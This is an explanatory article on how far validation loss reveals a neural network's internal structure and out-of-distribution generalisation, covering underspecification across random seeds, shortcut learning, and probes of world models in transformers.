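# Whether validation loss predicts internal structure and generalisation in neural networks

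## What validation loss measures and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or the opening words of a sentence, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an output, usually a set of probabilities for the possible answers. Training starts with random weights. An algorithm goes through a set of examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce this error, which is called the loss. Two training runs with the same examples and settings can still end with different weights if they use different random seeds. The seed is the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.

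The training loss is a network's average error on the examples used to train it. A low training loss is weak evidence that the network will do well on new examples, because a large network can memorise the ones it was trained on. Practitioners therefore hold out some data from the same source and measure the average error on it, which is the validation loss. Statisticians treat the source as a probability distribution over possible examples, so data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution. Generalisation means performance on inputs of either kind that the network did not see in training.

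Researchers use validation loss to choose between models and between training methods. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026), a study of small language models, follows the common procedure of keeping the saved copy of a model with the lowest validation loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) chose between training methods by validation loss and ran other benchmarks only after choosing. It is less clear how much validation loss reveals about a network's internal workings, its behaviour on different data and its response to more training.

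### Cross-entropy and its two parts

For networks that output probabilities, the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the network gives probability q(yᵢ | xᵢ) to the correct answer yᵢ for input xᵢ, its loss over n examples is

L = −(1/n) Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An example adds nothing to the sum if the network gave the correct answer a probability of 100%, about 1 nat if it gave 37%, and about 3 nats if it gave 5%. In a language model, each example is a token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, and the input is the text before it.

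Let p stand for the true probabilities in the source. The expected loss then splits into two terms:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the source, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains these terms using file storage. Entropy is the smallest average number of bits needed to store a sample from the source, cross-entropy is the average number needed with a code built for the model's probabilities, and KL divergence is the average number of extra bits that this code uses.

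Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" 80% of the time and "coffee" 20%. The entropy is 0.50 nats, which is the lowest expected loss any model can achieve. An underconfident model that gives each word 50% has an expected loss of 0.69, of which 0.19 is divergence. An overconfident model that gives "tea" about 96% also has an expected loss of 0.69.

Loss thus measures how far each model is from the source, but not how far two models are from each other. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the distance between models directly. They compared seven training runs of one 410-million-parameter model that differed only in random seed, and found divergences of around 0.1 bits per byte of text between the finished models. The entropy of the texts was about 0.71 bits per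 byte, so the differences between seeds are modest but well above zero.

The split also makes a single loss figure hard to interpret. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the entropy of human text is unknown, so nobody can tell how much of a model's loss is entropy and how much is the model's own shortfall. Kim and colleagues estimated the entropy of their text indirectly, by extrapolating the losses of three training methods to unlimited data. The extrapolated losses were between 1.89 and 1.96 nats per token, and would equal the entropy if the methods became perfect in that limit. Kim and colleagues expect these fits to be noisy.

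Comparisons between models are more reliable, because when two models are evaluated on the same validation data, the entropy cancels and the difference in loss equals the difference in divergence. A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in capability. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) reports a validation loss of 3.13 for a model with 180 million parameters and 2.79 for a much more capable one with 650 million. Researchers often report loss as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3.13 is a perplexity of about 23, equivalent to choosing among 23 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.79 is a perplexity of about 16.

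### What held-out data guarantee

The quantity of interest is the expected error over everything the data source could produce. Nobody can compute it without the source's exact distribution, which is unknown. *Generalization*, a chapter in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the standard remedy, which is to apply the same error formula to an independent random sample of withheld examples.

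Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured error rate, the share of answers that are wrong, is likely to be from the true rate. If the n validation examples are independent, the chance that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% with n = 10,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.014, so the measured rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one at least 95% of the time.

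The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size, design or training method, which is why held-out testing has become the normal form of evidence. Guarantees derived before testing are far weaker. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, they would require perhaps trillions of examples where thousands are enough in practice.

The guarantee holds only if the source stays the same and the validation set played no part in choosing the model. Choosing the best of 100 models fixed beforehand widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.0, and choosing among 1,000 widens it to 2.3, so simple selection does limited harm. Repeated adjustment is worse in principle. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes its model in response to a held-out score, the model depends on the held-out data and the classic argument no longer applies.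 Competition entrants can then climb the public ranking without improving their models. In practice, comparisons of public and final rankings across many competitions have found little substantial overfitting.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to error rates, where each answer counts as 0 or 1, but not directly to cross-entropy. It requires bounded quantities, and the log loss on a token has no upper limit because the model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) limits the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over all V tokens in the vocabulary. The loss on a token then cannot exceed log(V/α), a limit that *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) also uses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α at 1%, the limit is 15.4 nats,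 and applying Hoeffding's inequality to 10,000 independent documents gives a margin of 0.21 nats. The actual sampling error is usually much smaller, because few documents have losses near the limit.

The effective sample is also smaller than the token count, because tokens in the same document depend on each other. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) aims to handle this dependence. Kim and colleagues' validation set has 4 million tokens in 1,024 sequences, and for an argument that needs independent examples, the relevant sample size is much closer to 1,024.

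### What averaging hides

Suppose a language model learns a skill that matters for one token in a thousand and cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 1. The probability of the right token rises from 5% to 37%, a large change for anyone who relies on the skill, but the average loss falls by 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats.

To measure how much the final loss varies by chance, Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on 200 million tokens, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The standard deviation was about 0.008, and the gain from the skill is a quarter of that. A researcher would need roughly 135 runs with the skill and 135 without for the difference in average loss to be twice its standard error. The noise figure comes from one small set-up and may be lower in larger ones. Rare events would still contribute little to the average loss, and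 this applies equally to undesirable behaviour that seldom occurs in deployment.

Someone who knows which tokens exercise the skill can look at their losses separately and see the drop of 2 nats that is missing from the average. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) does this systematically by learning a weight for each validation token according to its relevance to a given ability. The weighted loss predicted models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a mean squared error of 0.00145, against 0.024 for the plain average. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, the plain average predicted scores slightly better.

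Averaging over tokens also hides sudden changes during training. A language model's validation loss usually falls along a regular curve, but *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed individual tokens through the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that they are learned in steps. The loss on a typical token stays on a plateau, drops within a short interval and settles on a lower plateau. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and recorded the midpoint of the drop as its learning time. The drops have similar shapes, but the learning times are very uneven, with many early and a long tail of late ones. Adding up copies of one standard drop, placed at the measured times, was enough to reproduce the slope of the smooth overall curve.

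Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the amount of data and the size of the model, across more than 110 runs and up to 6 billion parameters. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a similar explanation, in which a network learns discrete skills in order of how often they are useful. Wang and colleagues' measurements support the claim that learning is abrupt and staggered. But these are measurements of output, and a sudden drop in loss on a token does not establish that a new mechanism has formed inside the network.

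### Two rules that fit the same data

Enough data or better-chosen averages can overcome rarity, but the problem is harder when the source never produces the examples that matter. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built such a task from strings of brackets. The network must label each string true or false, and it could use either of two rules. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

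| String | Equal count | Properly nested | Occurs in the training source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | yes |
| `(()(` | false | false | yes |
| `())(` | true | false | no |

Every training string satisfies both rules or neither. The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but its first three characters include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so the rules disagree. The source leaves out all such strings, although they are common. Among strings with ten brackets of each kind, only one in eleven is properly nested, and the rules disagree on the rest. *Patterning* (2026), which uses the same task, notes that a model can reach perfect training accuracy with either rule and that only the excluded strings show which one it has learned.

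The validation set comes from the same source as the training set, so it has the same gap. If one network follows the equal-count rule and another follows the nested rule with equal confidence, they have the same expected validation loss, and even a billion validation strings would not separate them. Hoeffding's guarantee holds for both networks, but it covers only the source that supplied the examples, so it does not apply to "())(". This situation, in which many different networks do equally well on the training and validation data, is called underspecification.

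### Three separate questions

The first question is whether loss predicts internal structure, meaning how a network computes its answers. Researchers describe this structure at two levels. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Two networks could have identical losses on any data, in-distribution or out-of-distribution, and still differ inside. For example, one could apply the nested rule by keeping a running count of open brackets and checking that it never falls below zero and ends at zero. The other could delete adjacent pairs "()" until none remain, then accept the string if it is empty. Their losses could be identical because the two procedures agree on every possible string.

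Performance on different data is a property of a model's outputs, but the bracket strings show why validation loss alone cannot predict it. The prediction also depends on something that links the two, such as a tendency of training to favour one rule over another. In practice, the two can correlate well. When Kim and colleagues ran three question-answering benchmarks, the models with lower validation loss also made fewer errors on average.

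Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that networks generalise differently because their internal algorithms and representations differ. If so, studying a network's structure should help predict its behaviour on new data, which Li and colleagues tested on 270 bracket-classifying networks. Behaviour is a less reliable guide to structure, because two networks that behave alike may use different procedures.

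The third question is how a network will respond to further training. Developers commonly train a model on general data first (pretraining) and then on narrower data (fine-tuning). The effect of further training depends on the network's weights as well as its outputs. For example, consider a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs a × b × x for an input x. It outputs x both when a = b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the two versions have the same loss on every dataset. One small training step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first version and about 100 in the second. The same example, with the same step size, therefore changes the second version's output about fifty times as much.

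## Training runs with the same loss that generalise differently

Let L* be the lowest expected loss that a given type of network can reach on the training source. The near-optimal set contains every network whose expected loss is at most L* + ε, where ε is a margin too small to matter in practice. A successful training run ends in this set. A low validation loss is good evidence that a run has reached the set, but not of which network in the set it produced. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many members of the set.

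### Why many networks fit equally well

The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions because it places one constraint on two unknowns. Training examples constrain a network's weights in a similar way, and a network with more weights than examples usually has families of solutions that fit them all. Adding examples may not narrow the choice. In the bracket task, no number of strings from the training source could distinguish the two rules.

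Some of these solutions have different weights but identical outputs, like the two versions of the network that computes a × b × x. Others compute different functions but perform similarly on data from the training source. For example, two classifiers that are each 84% accurate on that data can still disagree on up to 32% of the examples.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard epidemic model that has only two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D they stay infectious. While almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.25 a day if β = 1.25 and D = 1, and also if β = 0.3 and D = 20. Both versions fit the early data, but about 2% of the population is infectious at the peak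 in the first and about 53% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D they started from.

They also studied a neural network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has one hidden layer, and training adjusts only the weights after that layer. The earlier weights keep their random starting values. In the limit of a very large network and dataset, any two random starts lead to the same in-distribution error, but the learned functions differ almost as much as that error allows. For each network, there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error but barely affects a network trained from another start. An adversary would have to choose that shift deliberately, so the result shows that networks with equal loss can differ greatly, but doesn't show that such differences are common in practice.

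### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found such differences on ordinary text. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

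MNLI's development set comes from the same source as its training data, and the 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on it. The set has 9,815 examples, so each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the whole range covers only about three standard errors. Pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

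The researchers then tested the copies on a challenge set called HANS. A challenge set contains test inputs on which rules that agree on the validation data give different answers. HANS targets shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers on the training source but fail when an incidental regularity changes. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence entails the second whenever the second contains only words from the first. In the pairs below, the first sentence never entails the second, so this rule is always wrong. Random guessing would score 50%.

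| Type of pair | Illustration | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the pilot. / The pilot thanked the nurse. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The guard behind the singer saw the boys. / The boys saw the singer. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The judge met the baker who the tailor praised. / The baker met the tailor. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
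| Conjunction | The girls saw the coach and the cook. / The coach saw the cook. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The poet was followed by the waiter. / The poet followed the waiter. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A copy scoring 0.0% answered as if it always applied the word-overlap rule, while one scoring 66.2% rejected the false inference in about two cases out of three. The low mean indicates that training on MNLI generally favours the shortcut, but the seed had a large effect on how strongly each copy relied on it. The seed made almost no difference on the passive sentences, where every copy failed.

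Earlier experiments had found similar spreads on artificial tasks that deliberately left out certain examples, but MNLI was not designed that way. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences between runs determine where each one ends up. They did not test this explanation directly. They also matched the copies on accuracy, but networks with equal accuracy can still differ in cross-entropy. Later researchers examined the weights and representations of the same copies for signs of the difference in generalisation.

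### A protocol for detecting underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general procedure:

1. Train the same model several times on the same data, changing only a choice that should leave held-out performance as it was, such as the random seed.
2. Confirm that held-out performance is nearly equal across the runs.
3. Give every model one or more stress tests, which check behaviour that the application requires but ordinary held-out data do not isolate. A stress test may compare subgroups, use data from a different source, or alter an input in a way that should not affect the answer.
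4. Measure the spread of the stress-test scores. Then check whether held-out performance predicts them and whether the differences are systematic.

The prediction check used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

In one application, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet's own validation images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs. On heavily pixelated versions, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A bigger classifier, pretrained on far more images, was more accurate under every corruption reported, but the standard deviation between its runs was still 1.9 points on reduced-contrast images, compared with 0.1 points on the originals.

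D'Amour and colleagues also tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Nurses usually take routine blood samples in the morning, and a sample at another hour often means that a patient needs closer monitoring. The time of a test is therefore a useful clue, but it depends on the hospital's routines. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using five seeds for each of three network designs. The versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection performance. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. In two versions that differed only in seed, many decisions changed after these changes to the data, but mostly for different patients or at different times in each version.

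For their third application, D'Amour and colleagues extended the BERT experiment by pretraining five large BERT models with different seeds and fine-tuning each one 20 times on MNLI. Validation accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was indistinguishable from zero (0.07). Runs that shared a pretraining seed tended to have similar stress-test scores, so some of the variation came from pretraining. Validation accuracy better predicted accuracy on sentences with spelling mistakes (rank correlation 0.40 to 0.43), possibly because these sentences are much closer to ordinary MNLI examples than those in HANS are.

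Rank agreement within such a group is low partly because the protocol selects models with nearly equal validation scores, which leaves little real variation to base predictions on. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the differences in ImageNet accuracy were about as large as randomly scattered errors would produce. The results therefore show that validation performance can't pick the best model from a closely matched group, but it may still be informative when models differ widely in quality.

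### Failures that all runs share

Poor performance on new data can also have a cause that affects every run. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had made around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have used information that is not in the image, so the most accurate classifier for that source has to use the ink. Any classifier trained well on this source will do worse on images without ink, whatever its random seed. They call this a structural failure, and correcting it reduces in-distribution accuracy.

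In an underspecified problem, one of the near-optimal networks may already behave as required, and choosing it need not lower in-distribution accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary example from the kidney study, where a model trained without time stamps did just as well on the held-out records.

Across repeated runs, a structural failure lowers all the scores together, while underspecification spreads them out. Most real results show both effects. Pixelation cut ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.4 points, so most of the damage was common to all seeds. The spread between runs mattered much more for the BERT copies on swapped sentences.

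Changing the seed explores only part of the set of near-optimal models, and every run may end in the same part because the training method favours it. A failure shared by all the runs therefore does not prove that the problem is structural. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues expect their experiments to underestimate underspecification.

### Language models trained from scratch

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning runs that start from the same weights. Runs trained from scratch could differ more in how they generalise, because they start from different weights, or less, because they are trained on far more data.

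In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with 80 to 250 random seeds per configuration. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the distribution of scores across seeds had two peaks, one for runs that generalised to the longer numbers and one for runs that mostly failed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

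A second task was to turn statements into questions. From "The dog that can swim does bark", a model should produce "Does the dog that can swim bark?" by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, giving "Can the dog that swim does bark?" Every question in the training data was consistent with both rules. With three layers, the models scored around 70% on test sentences where the two rules give different questions. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but they didn't all apply the same one.

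Zhao and colleagues also looked for two peaks in larger models. They took the pretrained language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of 90% news text and 10% questions from MMLU. Across 80 resets, the training losses formed a single smooth peak, but the MMLU accuracies formed one cluster near 0% and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence about generalisation because the models in the low cluster had failed to learn the multiple-choice format and the training source included MMLU questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reliably learned the format from the same mixture and split into two groups only when trained with fewer MMLU questions.

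Results from ordinary pretraining seem to vary less between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two outliers at 410 million parameters. Both outliers also had sudden spikes in training loss, so a researcher watching the loss could have noticed that something had gone wrong.

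Runs with similar average scores still gave many different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The final κ was about 0.5 on two tests where the models did better than guessing. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, two runs with this κ give the same answer about 62% of the time. Small models still guess on many questions, so some of the disagreement probably reflects weak preferences rather than different rules.

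*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the predictions of five seeds of each PolyPythias size throughout training. For about the first 16 steps, all models predicted every token with nearly equal probability. By step 256 they had learned how common each token is, and their predictions had become very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context and their predictions diverged sharply, although their loss kept falling. This is possible because the earlier models shared the error of ignoring context, and each run then corrected it differently.

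After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest finished about as different from one another as they had started. Rare words and content words, such as nouns and verbs, accounted for more of the remaining disagreement than frequent words and function words. Fehlauer and colleagues measured this on text from the training source, so their results show that runs differ even on such text, but not how the differences affect out-of-distribution behaviour.

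Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, compared the two kinds of generalisation directly. They trained transformers to add a sequence of numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number such as 3. The models first wrote out every intermediate result. The researchers then removed these steps from the training data one by one, until the models gave the answer immediately. They trained each configuration with 30 random seeds and counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95%.

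Many runs succeeded on sequences sampled like the training data but failed when the researchers changed the sampling so that the totals tended to differ. The sum of 25 numbers drawn evenly from 0, 1 and 2 almost always lies between 13 and 37, so a network could do very well in-distribution by learning the remainders only for totals in that range. This fits the suggestion by Tsilivis and colleagues that the final network may not learn to handle many numbers at once reliably from such samples, though it has to. Out-of-distribution accuracy also tended to fall as the researchers removed more steps, so the seed was not the only cause. Models that continued to write out all the steps showed little or no drop.

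Models pretrained with different seeds can also generalise differently after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new task about angles. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on out-of-distribution combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Runs with lower loss generalised somewhat better overall (a correlation of −0.41), but loss was little help in finding the best runs. The 27 runs with the lowest loss included two of the top 15, and a random choice of 27 would include one or two.

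### Which sizes researchers have tested

Among models trained from scratch, the clearest cases of runs learning different rules come from transformers with only a few layers, trained on artificial tasks. The PolyPythias runs, which train on ordinary text, go up to only 410 million parameters. van der Wal and colleagues also mention another team's ten training runs of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design, but that team had not released the models.

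Evidence from models with more than a billion parameters mostly concerns benchmark scores. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that random variation can move benchmark accuracy by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Validation loss can vary much less at this size. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.0002 to 0.003 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three different samples of text. The two experiments used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

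Average scores across many benchmarks can also vary less between training runs than scores on a specific skill. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a standard model averaged between 54.0 and 54.5 across a group of benchmarks, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. Three runs are too few to tell whether such scores form two groups.

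No experiment described here pretra­ined a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters several times and then tested the resulting models on challenge sets. Zhao and colleagues used partly reset models because training many large ones from scratch would have cost too much. The trends among smaller models don't settle what would happen at that scale, because they point in different directions. Larger PolyPythias models agreed more closely on ordinary text, but in the question task the larger transformers were the ones that split between two rules.

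## Low loss from shortcuts and partial rules

A rule narrower than the intended one can reach a low loss if the cases it gets wrong are rare in the data. Suppose a network must tell cows from camels in photographs, and 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that reads only the background is right on 95% of the images and wrong on every cow on sand and every camel on grass. If it always gives its answer a probability of 95%, its cross-entropy is 0.20 nats. A second classifier that recognises the animal, but is wrong on 5% of images for every combination of animal and background, has the same loss if it is equally confident.

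Researchers tell such classifiers apart by dividing the images into groups, here the four combinations of animal and background, and measuring accuracy in each. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of these accuracies, is 0% for the classifier that relies on the background and 95% for the one that recognises the animal. Unlike the bracket task's source, this one contains examples that separate the two rules, but finding them requires a record of each image's background, which most datasets lack.

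### Why training favours a shortcut

A network that recognised the animals perfectly would have a lower loss than either classifier, so it is not obvious why training should favour the background. The usual explanations are that the animal's shape is an unreliable clue or is harder to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed that training can produce a shortcut even when neither is true. They analysed linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and classify by the sign of the total. In their tasks, the shape features always determine the label, and the background is one extra feature, +1 or −1, that usually agrees with the label.

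Nagarajan and colleagues call the first cause geometric skew. With unlimited training, gradient descent on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. This is also the classifier with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. They observed that separating images by shape takes larger weights as the number of images grows. Using the background for the majority and small shape weights for the few exceptions takes smaller weights overall than separating all the images by shape, so the max-margin classifier combines the two.

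Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the weight on the background is at least 1 − 2√r. If r = 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6, and swapping the background changes the score by at least 1.2. This reverses the answer for any image that had a score of 1.

Statistical skew, the second cause, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At the start of training, every example has about the same influence. If the background agrees with the label in a share p of the images, the first step changes the background weight in proportion to p − (1 − p), which is 0.9 when p = 0.95. Later steps can undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls, so the background's influence relative to the shape declines only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate,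 the influence that remains after 1,000 steps is halved only after about a million steps.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers added an artificial feature to images of digits and to photographs, so that it agreed with the label in half of the images. They then duplicated the images in that half until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the added feature. The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and shortcuts in real tasks can have other causes.

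### Exceptions that a network memorises

A large network can learn the shortcut and still fit the exceptions in its training data by memorising them. Training loss is then close to zero on both the exceptions and the images the shortcut explains, so it can no longer be used to tell them apart. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looked for another signal in Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds shown against land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images.

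Kumar trained an image classifier until the loss stopped improving, then blurred each training image and recorded whether the predicted class changed. It changed for 70% of the images with a mismatched background and 6% of the others. Kumar argues that blurring easily disrupts a fit to one particular image but not a rule shared by thousands of images. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Blurring removes the bird's fine detail but keeps the background's colours, so the classifier may predict from the background when the two don't match.

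The signal was useful in either case. Kumar split each class into images that changed and images that did not, then retrained, sampling all four sets equally often. This raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Balancing the true groups gave 85.8%.

| Group | Ordinary training | Balanced using blur | Balanced using true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
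| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| Average, in the training set's proportions | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |

The last row is the average of these test accuracies, weighted by the size of each group in the training set. On a validation set with the same mixture, the three models would rank in the reverse order of their worst-group accuracy. Kumar used one dataset, one random seed and one strength of blur, so it is unclear how widely the method works.

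### Testing a route model for a map

Models that predict the next item in a sequence can also do well with an incomplete rule. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, each given as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. A world model here is a set of states and the rules for moving between them. For the taxi routes, it consists of the street map and the taxi's position and destination.

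The usual check is whether the model's next step is legal, but a model can pass it without tracking anything. The researchers give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until all are full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They therefore designed two tests that use longer continuations:

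1. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Any continuation the model accepts after one route should also be acceptable after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.
2. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states. The true map shows which continuations are legal after the first route but not the second, and the test measures how well the model's own list matches.

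They trained models on shortest routes, on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and on random walks. In the table, recall is the share of true differences that the model reproduced.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

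The figures for legal turns are rounded, since no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. However, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes and found that it included streets running in impossible directions. They concluded that even this model was very far from recovering the map.

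Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and came to a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from that activity at least 90% of the time. They also changed the encoded position to another intersection near the destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model then made the correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials.

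Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to the model losing its place on an accurate map. The internal codes for different intersections overlap, and the signal for the current intersection weakens on long routes when the destination is still far away. Training routes started 9 moves from the destination, but the routes used to reconstruct the map started a median of 32 moves away. When they strengthened the correct signal, the share of these routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A low compression score therefore does not prove that a model has no map.

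The original conclusion is better supported for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained with altered lengths. All three models choose legal turns almost every time on routes like those they trained on, but only the random-walk model has an accurate map.

### Testing an orbit model for the law of gravity

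Vafa and other colleagues then developed a test based on how a model learns new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call it an inductive bias probe, and it has four steps:

1. Choose the state that a correct world model would track. For a planet, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets in which the right output depends only on that state.
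3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions across the datasets and inputs with different states do not. A reference predictor that receives the true state supplies the standard of comparison.

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of positions in new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. In the probe, however, its copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

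Next they fine-tuned the model to predict the force of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for two masses a distance r apart. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered the true law from the reference predictor every time.

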